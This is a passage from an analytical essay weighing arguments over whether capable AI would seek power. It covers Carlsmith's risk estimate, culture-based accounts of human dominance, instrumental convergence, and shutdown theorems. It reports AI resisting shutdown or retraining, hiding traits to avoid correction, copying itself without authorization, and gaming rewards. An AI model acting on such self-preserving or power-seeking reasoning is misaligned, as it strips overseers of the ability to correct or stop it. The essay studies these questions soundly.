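Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The fifth row, at 5.4%, comes closest to domination. The final premise hardly lowers that figure, because he thought losing power in this way would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

He gave only 40% to the third premise because he found the difficulty hard to judge. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that training strongly against any power-seeking people could observe might help a lot. He gave 40% to the fifth row because an expensive disaster can fall far short of ending human control. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people usually respond to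 disasters.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that he discussed the subject most with people who already worried about it.

Some critics suspect that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the risk look small, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may bias him and his readers towards low estimates. It assumes that people are safe unless a series of things goes wrong, although they may have to get several things right to be safe.

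Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two sets of numbers agree. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Faster progress in AI could account for much of a rise of that size. Someone who thinks such systems are coming soon and that companies plainly want to build them might set the first two premises to 100%. With the other four unchanged, the six probabilities multiply to 9.9%. Anyone who makes those changes and still reaches an estimate far above or below 10% must disagree with Carlsmith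 about whether the machines would seek power and whether people could stop them.

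## The view that human power comes from culture and cooperation

The gorilla argument assumes that people rule other animals because people are more intelligent. Some anthropologists think this overstates the role of individual intelligence. In their view, people became powerful through cumulative culture and through cooperation in groups large enough to preserve inherited knowledge. If they are right, a machine would not gain power over people just by being more intelligent than any one person.

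Comparisons between nonhuman species give this view some support. AI Impacts notes, for example, that elephants don't dominate moths. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, makes a closer comparison, between chimpanzees and the lions and leopards that live alongside them and quite often kill them. An essay in Noema reports that its authors know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should dominate leopards. The culture view predicts roughly the pattern we see, with one species far ahead and no clear ranking among the rest, because only humans accumulate knowledge to any great extent.

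### Skills that nobody could invent alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit lived there by combining many skills. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with thread made from sinew. Their needles left holes narrower than the thread, which helped keep boots waterproof. There were no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and filled them with seal fat. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, and strengthened the bows with a woven web of sinew. Boyd and his co-authors doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

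Several expeditions have tested the idea by accident. In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a three-year supply of food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit have raised children in that region for at least 700 years. Starting in 1903, Roald Amundsen also spent two winters on the island, but he sought help from the local Netsilik people. They taught him to dress in skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds, and his expedition became the first to get through the passage.

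Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe a similar disaster in the Australian desert. Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in 1861 on their way back from the north coast. They saw Aboriginal people making bread from nardoo, a fern, and copied them. But nardoo is toxic unless prepared in a particular way, which they had not learned. Both men died after weeks of eating what seemed to be enough food. Their companion John King survived because the Yantruwanta people took him in.

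These stories show that intelligent people without local knowledge can fail badly, even with months or years to learn. But the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so comparing them can reveal only the effect of culture. Intelligence matters too, since a chimpanzee would not have learned to sew a waterproof boot even from the best Netsilik teachers.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a more telling case than the explorers, who were strangers and often ill. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the group's older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and the three-pronged spears they had used for fishing, but could no longer make them. Their numbers fell for about forty years, although the streams were full of fish. Then migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population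 grew again.

Copying alone would not have made people more powerful, however. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a model that Henrich and McElreath describe. In a simplified version, knowing the right technique is worth *b*, and working it out for yourself costs *c*, so an independent learner ends up with *b* − *c*. A copier avoids the cost but may pick up a technique that no longer works, and so ends up on average with *qb*, where *q* is the chance that it still does. Copiers do well while they are rare. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, *q* falls, and copying stops spreading when

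qb = b − c

At that point, everybody does exactly as well as if nobody had ever copied. The result changes if people improve what they copy, because each learner can then start from a technique that took many lifetimes to develop. So a successful culture needs people who test and invent as well as people who imitate.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If learning from others is what sets people apart, young children should already be unusually good at it, even at an age when they are no better than apes at other things. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social,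 such as following someone's gaze or learning a trick by watching someone do it.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
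| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap by far was in learning from a demonstration. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones.

The tie on physical tasks is partly due to a single task. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, but much worse on the fourth, which gave each participant one try at reaching a reward with a stick. Without it, the children's average for cause and effect would be about 80%, against 63% for the chimpanzees. Herrmann's team acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be much closer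 to what most people mean by intelligence.

All the testers were human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage on social tasks. The researchers answer that earlier studies using these tasks found no significant difference between having a human partner and having another ape, and that the apes were less shy than the children.

In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) later gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's. They were surprised to find that the monkeys scored about as well as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either a bigger brain makes little difference to these skills, or the tasks are too easy to show the difference.

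The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Testing toddlers is a sensible way to separate the human mind from schooling, but it can't show how well adults reason. The experiment is good evidence that people are specialised from an early age for learning from one another, but weak evidence that they are otherwise no cleverer than chimpanzees. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better at planning and causal reasoning, but that this isn't enough to explain human success.

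### What culture requires of a mind

Defenders of the intelligence explanation can reply that cumulative culture is a product of intelligence. Moths have existed far longer than people without developing one. The fullest version of this argument is in *The cognitive niche* (2010), where the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together, as parts of a way of life based on using knowledge. People work out how to get past the defences of plants and animals, for example with traps and weapons, and language lets them share what they discover.

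Some of the evidence from researchers who stress culture fits this reply. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and computer programs develop virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, but human reasoning was also important in producing innovations. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that zoo orangutans from the more sociable Sumatran species solved problems better than those from the more solitary Bornean species. A species with more chances to learn from others may therefore evolve greater individual intelligence too.

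Boyd and Richerson (1996) offer a reason why culture like this is so rare. In their models, the ability to learn complex skills from others is an advantage once it is common, but seldom while it is rare. The first animal able to copy a complicated tool would have had no complicated tools to copy. Humans seem to be the only species to have got far past that barrier.

Culture and intelligence are compatible explanations. A certain kind of mind made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of human power. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes well how fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, produces things that no single genius could invent. This doesn't imply that making the individual mind ten times better would make its owner ten times more powerful.

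### Three hundred thousand years with a large brain

The timing of human success also tests whether large brains gave people power directly. If they did, the power should have followed soon after. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) estimates that about 290,000 years, roughly 97% of the species' history, passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the invention of farming. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, human artefacts were until recently not obviously more complex than those made by creatures with little intelligence and no culture. Many early shelters, for example, were about as complex as a weaver bird's nest.

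Humanity gained nearly all of its present power in the last 10,000 years. *Trust and Cooperation* points out that such rapid changes suggest cultural evolution, because genes change slowly, and attributes the changes partly to wider cooperation. A child born 10,000 years ago could presumably have learned to fly an aeroplane if she had grown up today, so the intelligence explanation in its simplest form does not account for the growth in human power since then.

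It is easy to exaggerate how little power early humans had. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the discussion below the forum post on chimpanzees, says that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although researchers still dispute how much climate contributed. Human brains had reached roughly today's size by 300,000 years ago, but skulls suggest that they kept changing shape for most of the time since, so people's minds may have changed too.

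Steady accumulation of knowledge would also produce a long delay before people became powerful. Suppose a population's useful knowledge doubled every 15,000 years. In 300,000 years it would double 20 times and grow about a millionfold. Halfway through, people would have had only a thousandth of the final total, and an observer at that point could easily have concluded that their intelligence was useless. Half of the total would have arrived in the last 15,000 years. The delay is therefore strong evidence that intelligence brings power through accumulation, and poor evidence that it brings no power at all. For machines, the thing to worry about is how fast they would accumulate knowledge.

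### Lasting a long time and having power

Klotz, who works at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, doubts that general intelligence has proved its worth. He argues that people call themselves the most successful species because they judge success by technology and control of the environment, both of which intelligence is good at producing. He prefers to measure success by how long a lineage lasts, because every species can be compared this way and a species has to exist before it can achieve anything else. He accepts that biologists could use other measures, such as geographic range, total mass or ecological impact.

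By this measure people have achieved very little so far. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for about three billion. When an asteroid helped to wipe out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the traits that helped animals survive included small bodies, broad diets and burrowing, but not intelligence. Klotz also cites research showing that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today because they breed slowly. People went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years, and he argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it.

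Klotz compares a single species, *Homo sapiens*, with horseshoe crabs, a long series of related species, most of which are extinct. A fairer comparison would be with the primates, which have lasted for tens of millions of years. Klotz also picks out the longest survivors, but almost every lineage that died out lacked general intelligence too. And a species that appeared 300,000 years ago could not have lasted longer than that, however good its strategy. Klotz concedes that it is too early to judge, and mainly claims that nobody should assume the answer.

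The gorilla argument is about power over others, and a species' survival, however long, doesn't measure that. Horseshoe crabs outlasted the dinosaurs, yet drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of them on the American coast each year and draw some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination. Klotz accepts that people are ecologically dominant and that better technology has decided many contests, so his evidence doesn't undermine the fact that the gorilla argument starts from.

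His argument does bear on how long intelligent machines would rule. He thinks even an AI that shared human values could create dangers it failed to foresee, and machines might then ruin themselves along with everyone else. (Software, at least, would not have the disadvantage of slow breeding.) But even a short period of rule can permanently harm those under it. Hunters took only a few decades to kill most of North America's billions of passenger pigeons, and the species never recovered.

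### A step that nobody can take twice

Vinding uses the history of culture to argue that the gap between machines and people will not be like the gap between people and chimpanzees. He identifies two differences between humans and chimpanzees that he calls "zero-to-one". People have symbolic language, which lets them build up theories of the world, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. A superintelligence could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics, like chimpanzees, to having some. Similarly, people went from using only the energy in their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and harvesting more would only be an increase in quantity.

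Vinding adds that people could understand a more intelligent machine far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand humans because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they have sciences that apply to many possible minds.

This is probably true, but people can understand an opponent and still be unable to stop it. Magnus Carlsen understands chess better than almost anyone alive, but he would still lose nearly every game to the best chess engine.

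A difference in quantity can also be enough for one group to dominate another. When British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803, both they and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had language and tools developed over thousands of years, and there is no reason to think that their brains differed. Guns, numbers and disease were enough for the colonists to take the island by 1835 and move most of the surviving Aboriginal people to a smaller one. The case supports the view that culture brings power, since intelligence can't explain the outcome, but it makes Vinding's distinction much less reassuring than it might seem.

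The distinction also doesn't rule out a further step of the same kind. Such a step may be hard to foresee, as writing would have been for people who lived before it. One candidate is the ability to copy a whole trained mind, which no animal has ever had.

Vinding says his argument is no reason for complacency. He mainly disputes the idea that an improvement in one machine's design could suddenly put it ahead of everyone else. He argues that if human power came from exchanges among many brains over thousands of years, people should not expect a better "brain" in one machine to achieve the same on its own. This is his strongest point, and the case of Tasmania does not weaken it.

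### Machines that inherit human culture

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model starts with much of what earlier generations of humans learned, because companies train it on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. In this respect it is more like Amundsen, who had teachers, than Franklin, who had none. So people can't use the culture view to argue that machines lack whatever made humans powerful. One contributor to the forum discussion suspects that someone with today's training methods and computers in 1950, but no internet to train on, might not have achieved much. That is a guess, but it fits the culture view well.

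This inheritance is incomplete, though. Franklin's library was no substitute for what the Netsilik knew. People pass on much of their practical skill by showing one another what to do, and a machine trained mainly on text gets less of that skill.

The clearest advantage machines have is in keeping and spreading knowledge. A young Netsilik took years to learn to hunt seals, and one epidemic could destroy a people's knowledge of how to build a kayak. A company can store a trained model and copy it exactly. If one copy finds a better way to do something, it can leave instructions for the others, or engineers can train the improvement into the next model.

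Humans have had roughly 12,000 generations in 300,000 years, at 25 years each. Machines that passed on their improvements once a day would complete 12,000 rounds in about 33 years, and they would start from present human knowledge. But a round is useful only if somebody has discovered something worth passing on, and experiments take time. By Rogers' result, machines that copied one another's answers without checking them against the world would be like his copiers, and would gain little from being numerous.

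In the experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups produced the most complex innovations when information was easy to obtain and populations were large but only partly connected. Machines can easily be numerous and have access to information, but a thousand copies of one model may all have the same blind spots, much as Franklin's 129 men all lacked the same knowledge. Variety would have to come from different models, or from copies with different experience.

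Intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily cooperate with one another either. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human cooperation to a foraging life in which people lived and worked with non-relatives and moved often between camps. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than people do if they all pursued the same goal. But two copies working for rival companies could have opposite goals, and there is no general reason to expect machines to side with one another against people.

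### Which versions of the gorilla argument survive

The culture view counts most against the version of the fear in which a single brilliant machine gains power within days by outthinking everyone else. Nobody has ever gained power over a society without using tools, knowledge and helpers that a society had already produced. A machine might take over human tools instead of building its own, but then the outcome would depend heavily on which tools it could reach.

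Even if human power comes from culture and cooperation, the gorilla argument still applies to groups of machines. If a population of machines shared what it learned, improved on it faster than people could and acted together, it might come to rule people for much the same reasons that people came to rule gorillas. No single machine would need to be superintelligent, just as the farmers who cleared gorilla forest did not need to be geniuses. This arguably makes the danger more plausible, because large numbers of fairly capable machines are a smaller step from present technology than one machine that is better than everyone at everything.

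The comparison with gorillas also fits a society of machines less well because machines, unlike gorillas, would develop inside human culture, using human languages, laboratories and companies. People could learn from the machines' discoveries and use some machines to check others. The machines' power would also probably grow over years, in ways people could measure, such as the number of copies running, the amount of work they did without human help and the number of factories they controlled. Anyone trying to prevent domination would therefore have to limit what machines can share, copy and own, as well as how intelligent they become.

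## The view that intelligence brings no wish to rule

Many scientists who reject the fear argue that machines might become able to take over and still have no interest in doing so. They accept that intelligence helps an agent get what it wants, but deny that it makes the agent want power over anyone.

*Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) is the best-known statement of this view. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes, because goals have to come from something other than intelligence. He attributes the occasional despot to the way natural selection shaped human brains, and therefore charges that takeover stories project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He finds it telling that few prophets of AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilization.

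The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have more offspring, so people came to associate it with dominance. Natural selection also gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they can serve whatever goals people set for them.

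This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a mind becomes ambitious just by becoming clever. A chess program can beat every person alive without caring whether it plays again. Pinker also expected engineers to add safeguards at leisure, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That reassurance has held up badly, but his argument about goals doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

### Elephants, orangutans and leaders

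Zador and LeCun support their argument with examples from elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, they write, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

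Field research on Asian elephants supports the claim about females. But female African savannah elephants, which are about as intelligent, do have hierarchies, in which older females usually outrank younger ones. Zador and LeCun therefore picked a species that suits their argument. Still, the difference between the two species suggests that intelligence doesn't determine how much animals compete for rank. The claim about testosterone is weaker. Among ring-tailed lemurs, for instance, females outrank males even though males have more testosterone.

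Zador and LeCun also claim that the people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". In 2004 the psychologist Timothy Judge and two colleagues pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after statistical corrections. That accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership, so leaders tend to be slightly more intelligent than other people but are seldom the most intelligent. However, the studies measured who led or seemed like a leader, not who wanted power, and someone can want power badly and never get it.

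The examples of animals and leaders generally support the claim that the drive to dominate can vary independently of intelligence, but they don't show that an agent without that drive has no reason to seek power. A woman who dislikes politics may still run for the school board to get a leaking school roof fixed, because the board controls the money.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

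Pinker asks why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. The usual answer is that a safeguard might stop it from finishing its task. Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes his explanation of why it would avoid being switched off: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The robot only has to understand that it can't deliver the coffee once it is switched off, which doesn't require a survival instinct.

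Survival is then an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would have a strong drive toward self-preservation unless their makers built them otherwise. Nick Bostrom later gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He claimed that certain instrumental goals would help with many different final goals in many situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them.

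The usual list of things that are useful for almost any project includes money, computers and tools, and also keeping one's present goals. Someone devoted to saving a forest would refuse a pill that made her want to cut it down, because the forest would be worse off if she took it. A machine could object to retraining for the same reason.

Together these goals could lead a machine to dominate people even if it had no wish to. As long as people can switch a machine off, retrain it or take away its computers, it needs their consent to carry out its plans. A machine with an ambitious task would do better if it no longer needed that consent. It could also have reasons to escape people's control that depend on how they treat it, such as expecting them to attack first. On this reply, nearly everything that Pinker, Zador and LeCun say about evolution is true, but that does not make people safe.

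### Three outcomes against one

A small example shows why survival might be useful for so many goals. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, and that each of the four outcomes has a random value, drawn independently from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so a machine that always chooses the best one would refuse shutdown 75% of the time, even though nobody gave its survival any value. With 99 outcomes available if it stays on, it would refuse 99% of the time.

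The effect depends on the machine being able to choose among the three outcomes. If staying on led to one of them at random, the machine would compare their average value with the value of shutdown. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would prefer to stay on only half the time.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about this in a much more general setting, where an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They define power roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. In the example, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three other outcomes averages 0.75, so the machine has more power if it stays on.

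Their reasoning relies on symmetry. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner's group showed that in many environments, the best course of action for most possible reward functions, in this sense of "most", tends to keep options open. Avoiding shutdown is an important special case, since a machine that has been shut down has very few options.

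The theorems describe agents that always choose the best action, and they count possible goals regardless of which ones anybody would build. Both limits matter when people apply the result to real AI systems.

### Goals that nobody picks at random

Companies do not choose a machine's goals at random. Most ways of piling up bricks don't make a house, but this tells us little about what builders will build. Likewise, a designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can aim for one of the 6 assignments in which shutdown has the highest value, even though there are 18 others.

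However, training may not determine exactly which goal a machine learns, because many goals can fit the same rewards yet favor different actions in situations that never came up. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

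The example with random values can be adapted to show what is at stake. Suppose training succeeds in giving shutdown a high value, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, but leaves the values of *n* other outcomes random. The chance that at least one of them is worth more than shutdown is

1 − *s*ⁿ

| Value that training gives to shutdown | 3 other outcomes | 30 other outcomes | 300 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
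| 0.5 | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A machine that accepts shutdown when it has few options might refuse once it has many, even though its attitude to shutdown hasn't changed. This is a reason not to rely too much on the good behaviour of limited systems.

But training could also make a machine care about how it reaches an outcome. If ignoring a request to stop makes every resulting outcome worse by a full point, no outcome the machine can reach by staying on will beat shutdown, however many there are. The table assumes that training does not do this.

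A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley has a similar gap. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains that Thornley imagines an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares this with walking his dog, which picks up something disgusting and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but the request changes what the dog prefers to do.

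Whether engineers can train a machine to respond to requests as reliably as a good dog is an empirical question. They have made mistakes with simpler goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

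Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, which refused and said that the aim was to save lives. This shows that a model can recognize a bad reading of its instructions, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing.

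### From finding power useful to seizing it

Even if power would help a machine, the machine may not seek it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Most people who pursue money and influence do not want to rule the world, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish that machines would.

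The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also argued that the tendency is weaker than its defenders suggest. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that random desires make some choices more likely but do not guarantee them. In the example with four outcomes, a quarter of the machines would accept shutdown even without training.

The size of the advantage also matters. Suppose the machine loses a quarter of a point by resisting shutdown, because resisting takes effort or risks punishment. The chance that resisting is still worthwhile falls from 75% to about 50%, and with a loss of half a point it falls to about 27%. *The Veto Variable* defends the argument for convergence but concedes that knowing only the direction of a preference gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

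*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations nobody can say which option brings more power, so the theory predicts little. For example, a new factory and a better reputation may both give a company power, but it may be unclear which gives more. The theory is more useful, and the objections to it are weakest, when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve many goals better than almost anything else. A machine might therefore show little interest in power for years, then pursue it once it could take control.

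That prediction assumes that the machine looks for the best way to reach its goals and takes any good opportunity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful machines need to be like this. She imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off. A smarter one also opens the windows. The most extreme pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks a machine could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of simple rules, without looking for new ways to make it tidy. Employers often prefer workers who follow rules over workers who serve the company in unforeseen ways, so customers may prefer rule-following machines too.

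The view that intelligence brings no wish to rule is a serious objection, because it identifies a kind of machine that could be useful without being ambitious. Its weakness is that customers also want machines that can finish long projects and get around unexpected obstacles, and a person who tries to stop the project can be one of those obstacles. Companies would have to sell machines that are persistent but don't resist their customers, and it is hard to know in advance when persistence will become resistance.

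Pinker's own answer to the single-minded machine is less convincing. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he says that an AI with a single goal is artificial but not intelligent. This conflicts with his earlier point that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are separate, a machine could pursue one foolish goal brilliantly. Pinker may be right that engineers would avoid building such a machine, but that doesn't show it would lack intelligence.

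### Wild animals and domestic ones

Zador and LeCun's argument also depends on AI systems not having evolved. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that they are starting to evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning and reply to it.

Natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which requires living tissue: individuals must differ, the differences must affect which of them survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because many versions exist, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later versions. He expects companies and governments to hand over more decisions to the most effective systems to beat their rivals. He also expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, and thinks the most selfish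 ones will eventually win.

Boudry and Friederich agree that the three conditions may hold, but point out that they hold for dog breeding too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from having puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers can also change a design deliberately or borrow an idea from a rival, so AI doesn't have to develop through small accidental changes.

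Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison with breeding doesn't show that AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But the comparison does undermine the inference that competition produces selfishness. Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed, because passengers want to be safe and regulators punish carelessness. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI would be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

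One weakness of the analogy is that a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for, whereas an intelligent machine might, and could hide any trait that would lead people to retrain it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would hide its selfishness only if it were selfish already, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. This answer works only if evolution is the only possible source of the motive, and instrumental convergence offers another. A machine with an unselfish goal, such as curing a disease in a way its makers dislike, would also have a reason to avoid retraining. Boudry and Friederich expressly leave instrumental convergence aside, so their paper doesn't answer the objection in this form.

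### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels continued the debate in *PNAS* with their paper *Evolvable AI*. They think AI that can evolve in the full Darwinian sense may emerge soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

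In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry answers several objections to the comparison with breeding. The main one is that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for greater intelligence, and human control depends on people being more intelligent than what they control. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess computer deals only with a chessboard, while a system that can write software and read its makers' plans has far more ways to affect whether they can control it.

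Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody has overall control of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and users may select for traits that its makers tried to remove, such as the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of separate farmers also bred crops and dogs, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. In his view, if people make an AI addictive or aggressive, the harm it does still comes from human purposes. That is a fair reply to the claim that evolution is already making AI selfish, but it does not make the harm less serious.

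Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that return to the wild, says that domestication "is not always a one-way process". Attempts to destroy escaped AI might also favour the copies best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller's group are less willing to wait and see than Boudry, who expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the others.

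In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accepted that this copying was not yet a result of evolution, but said it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They wanted regulators to act before the evidence is complete, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

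In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival, while a program has narrow targets that depend on the situation. He says that an AI system without a request will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". This describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours on a task and meets obstacles along the way. The coffee robot also has only a narrow target, and that target gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Boudry's distinction is therefore a stronger argument against AI having an evolved survival instinct than against it having an instrumental reason to survive.

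### What observations could settle it

One useful experiment would be to give capable agents many different tasks and clearly ask them to stop halfway. In some trials, the agents would know that another system would finish the work. An agent with a survival instinct should resist in both cases. An agent that values survival only as a means to finishing its task should resist mainly when the task would otherwise fail. If Pinker is right, agents should resist little in either case, unless their training or instructions encouraged it.

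Testing whether models resist shutdown requires very clear instructions. Thorstad reports that some leading models kept working after a shutdown warning in one experiment, but that explaining exactly how to shut down removed the effect in three models tested later. Confusion about instructions would explain that pattern better than a drive to survive. Resistance would be much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence if it appeared across many goals, persisted after clear requests and grew with ability. If agents kept accepting shutdown as they became more capable, even when it ruined a long project, that would support Pinker's view.

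Good behaviour would be weaker evidence of the agents' goals if they could tell they were being tested, since a machine that wanted to avoid retraining would also comply. Researchers would need tests that the agents couldn't recognize, or a way to read their goals from their internal workings. No one can safely stage the most revealing case, in which a machine really could take control and knew it.

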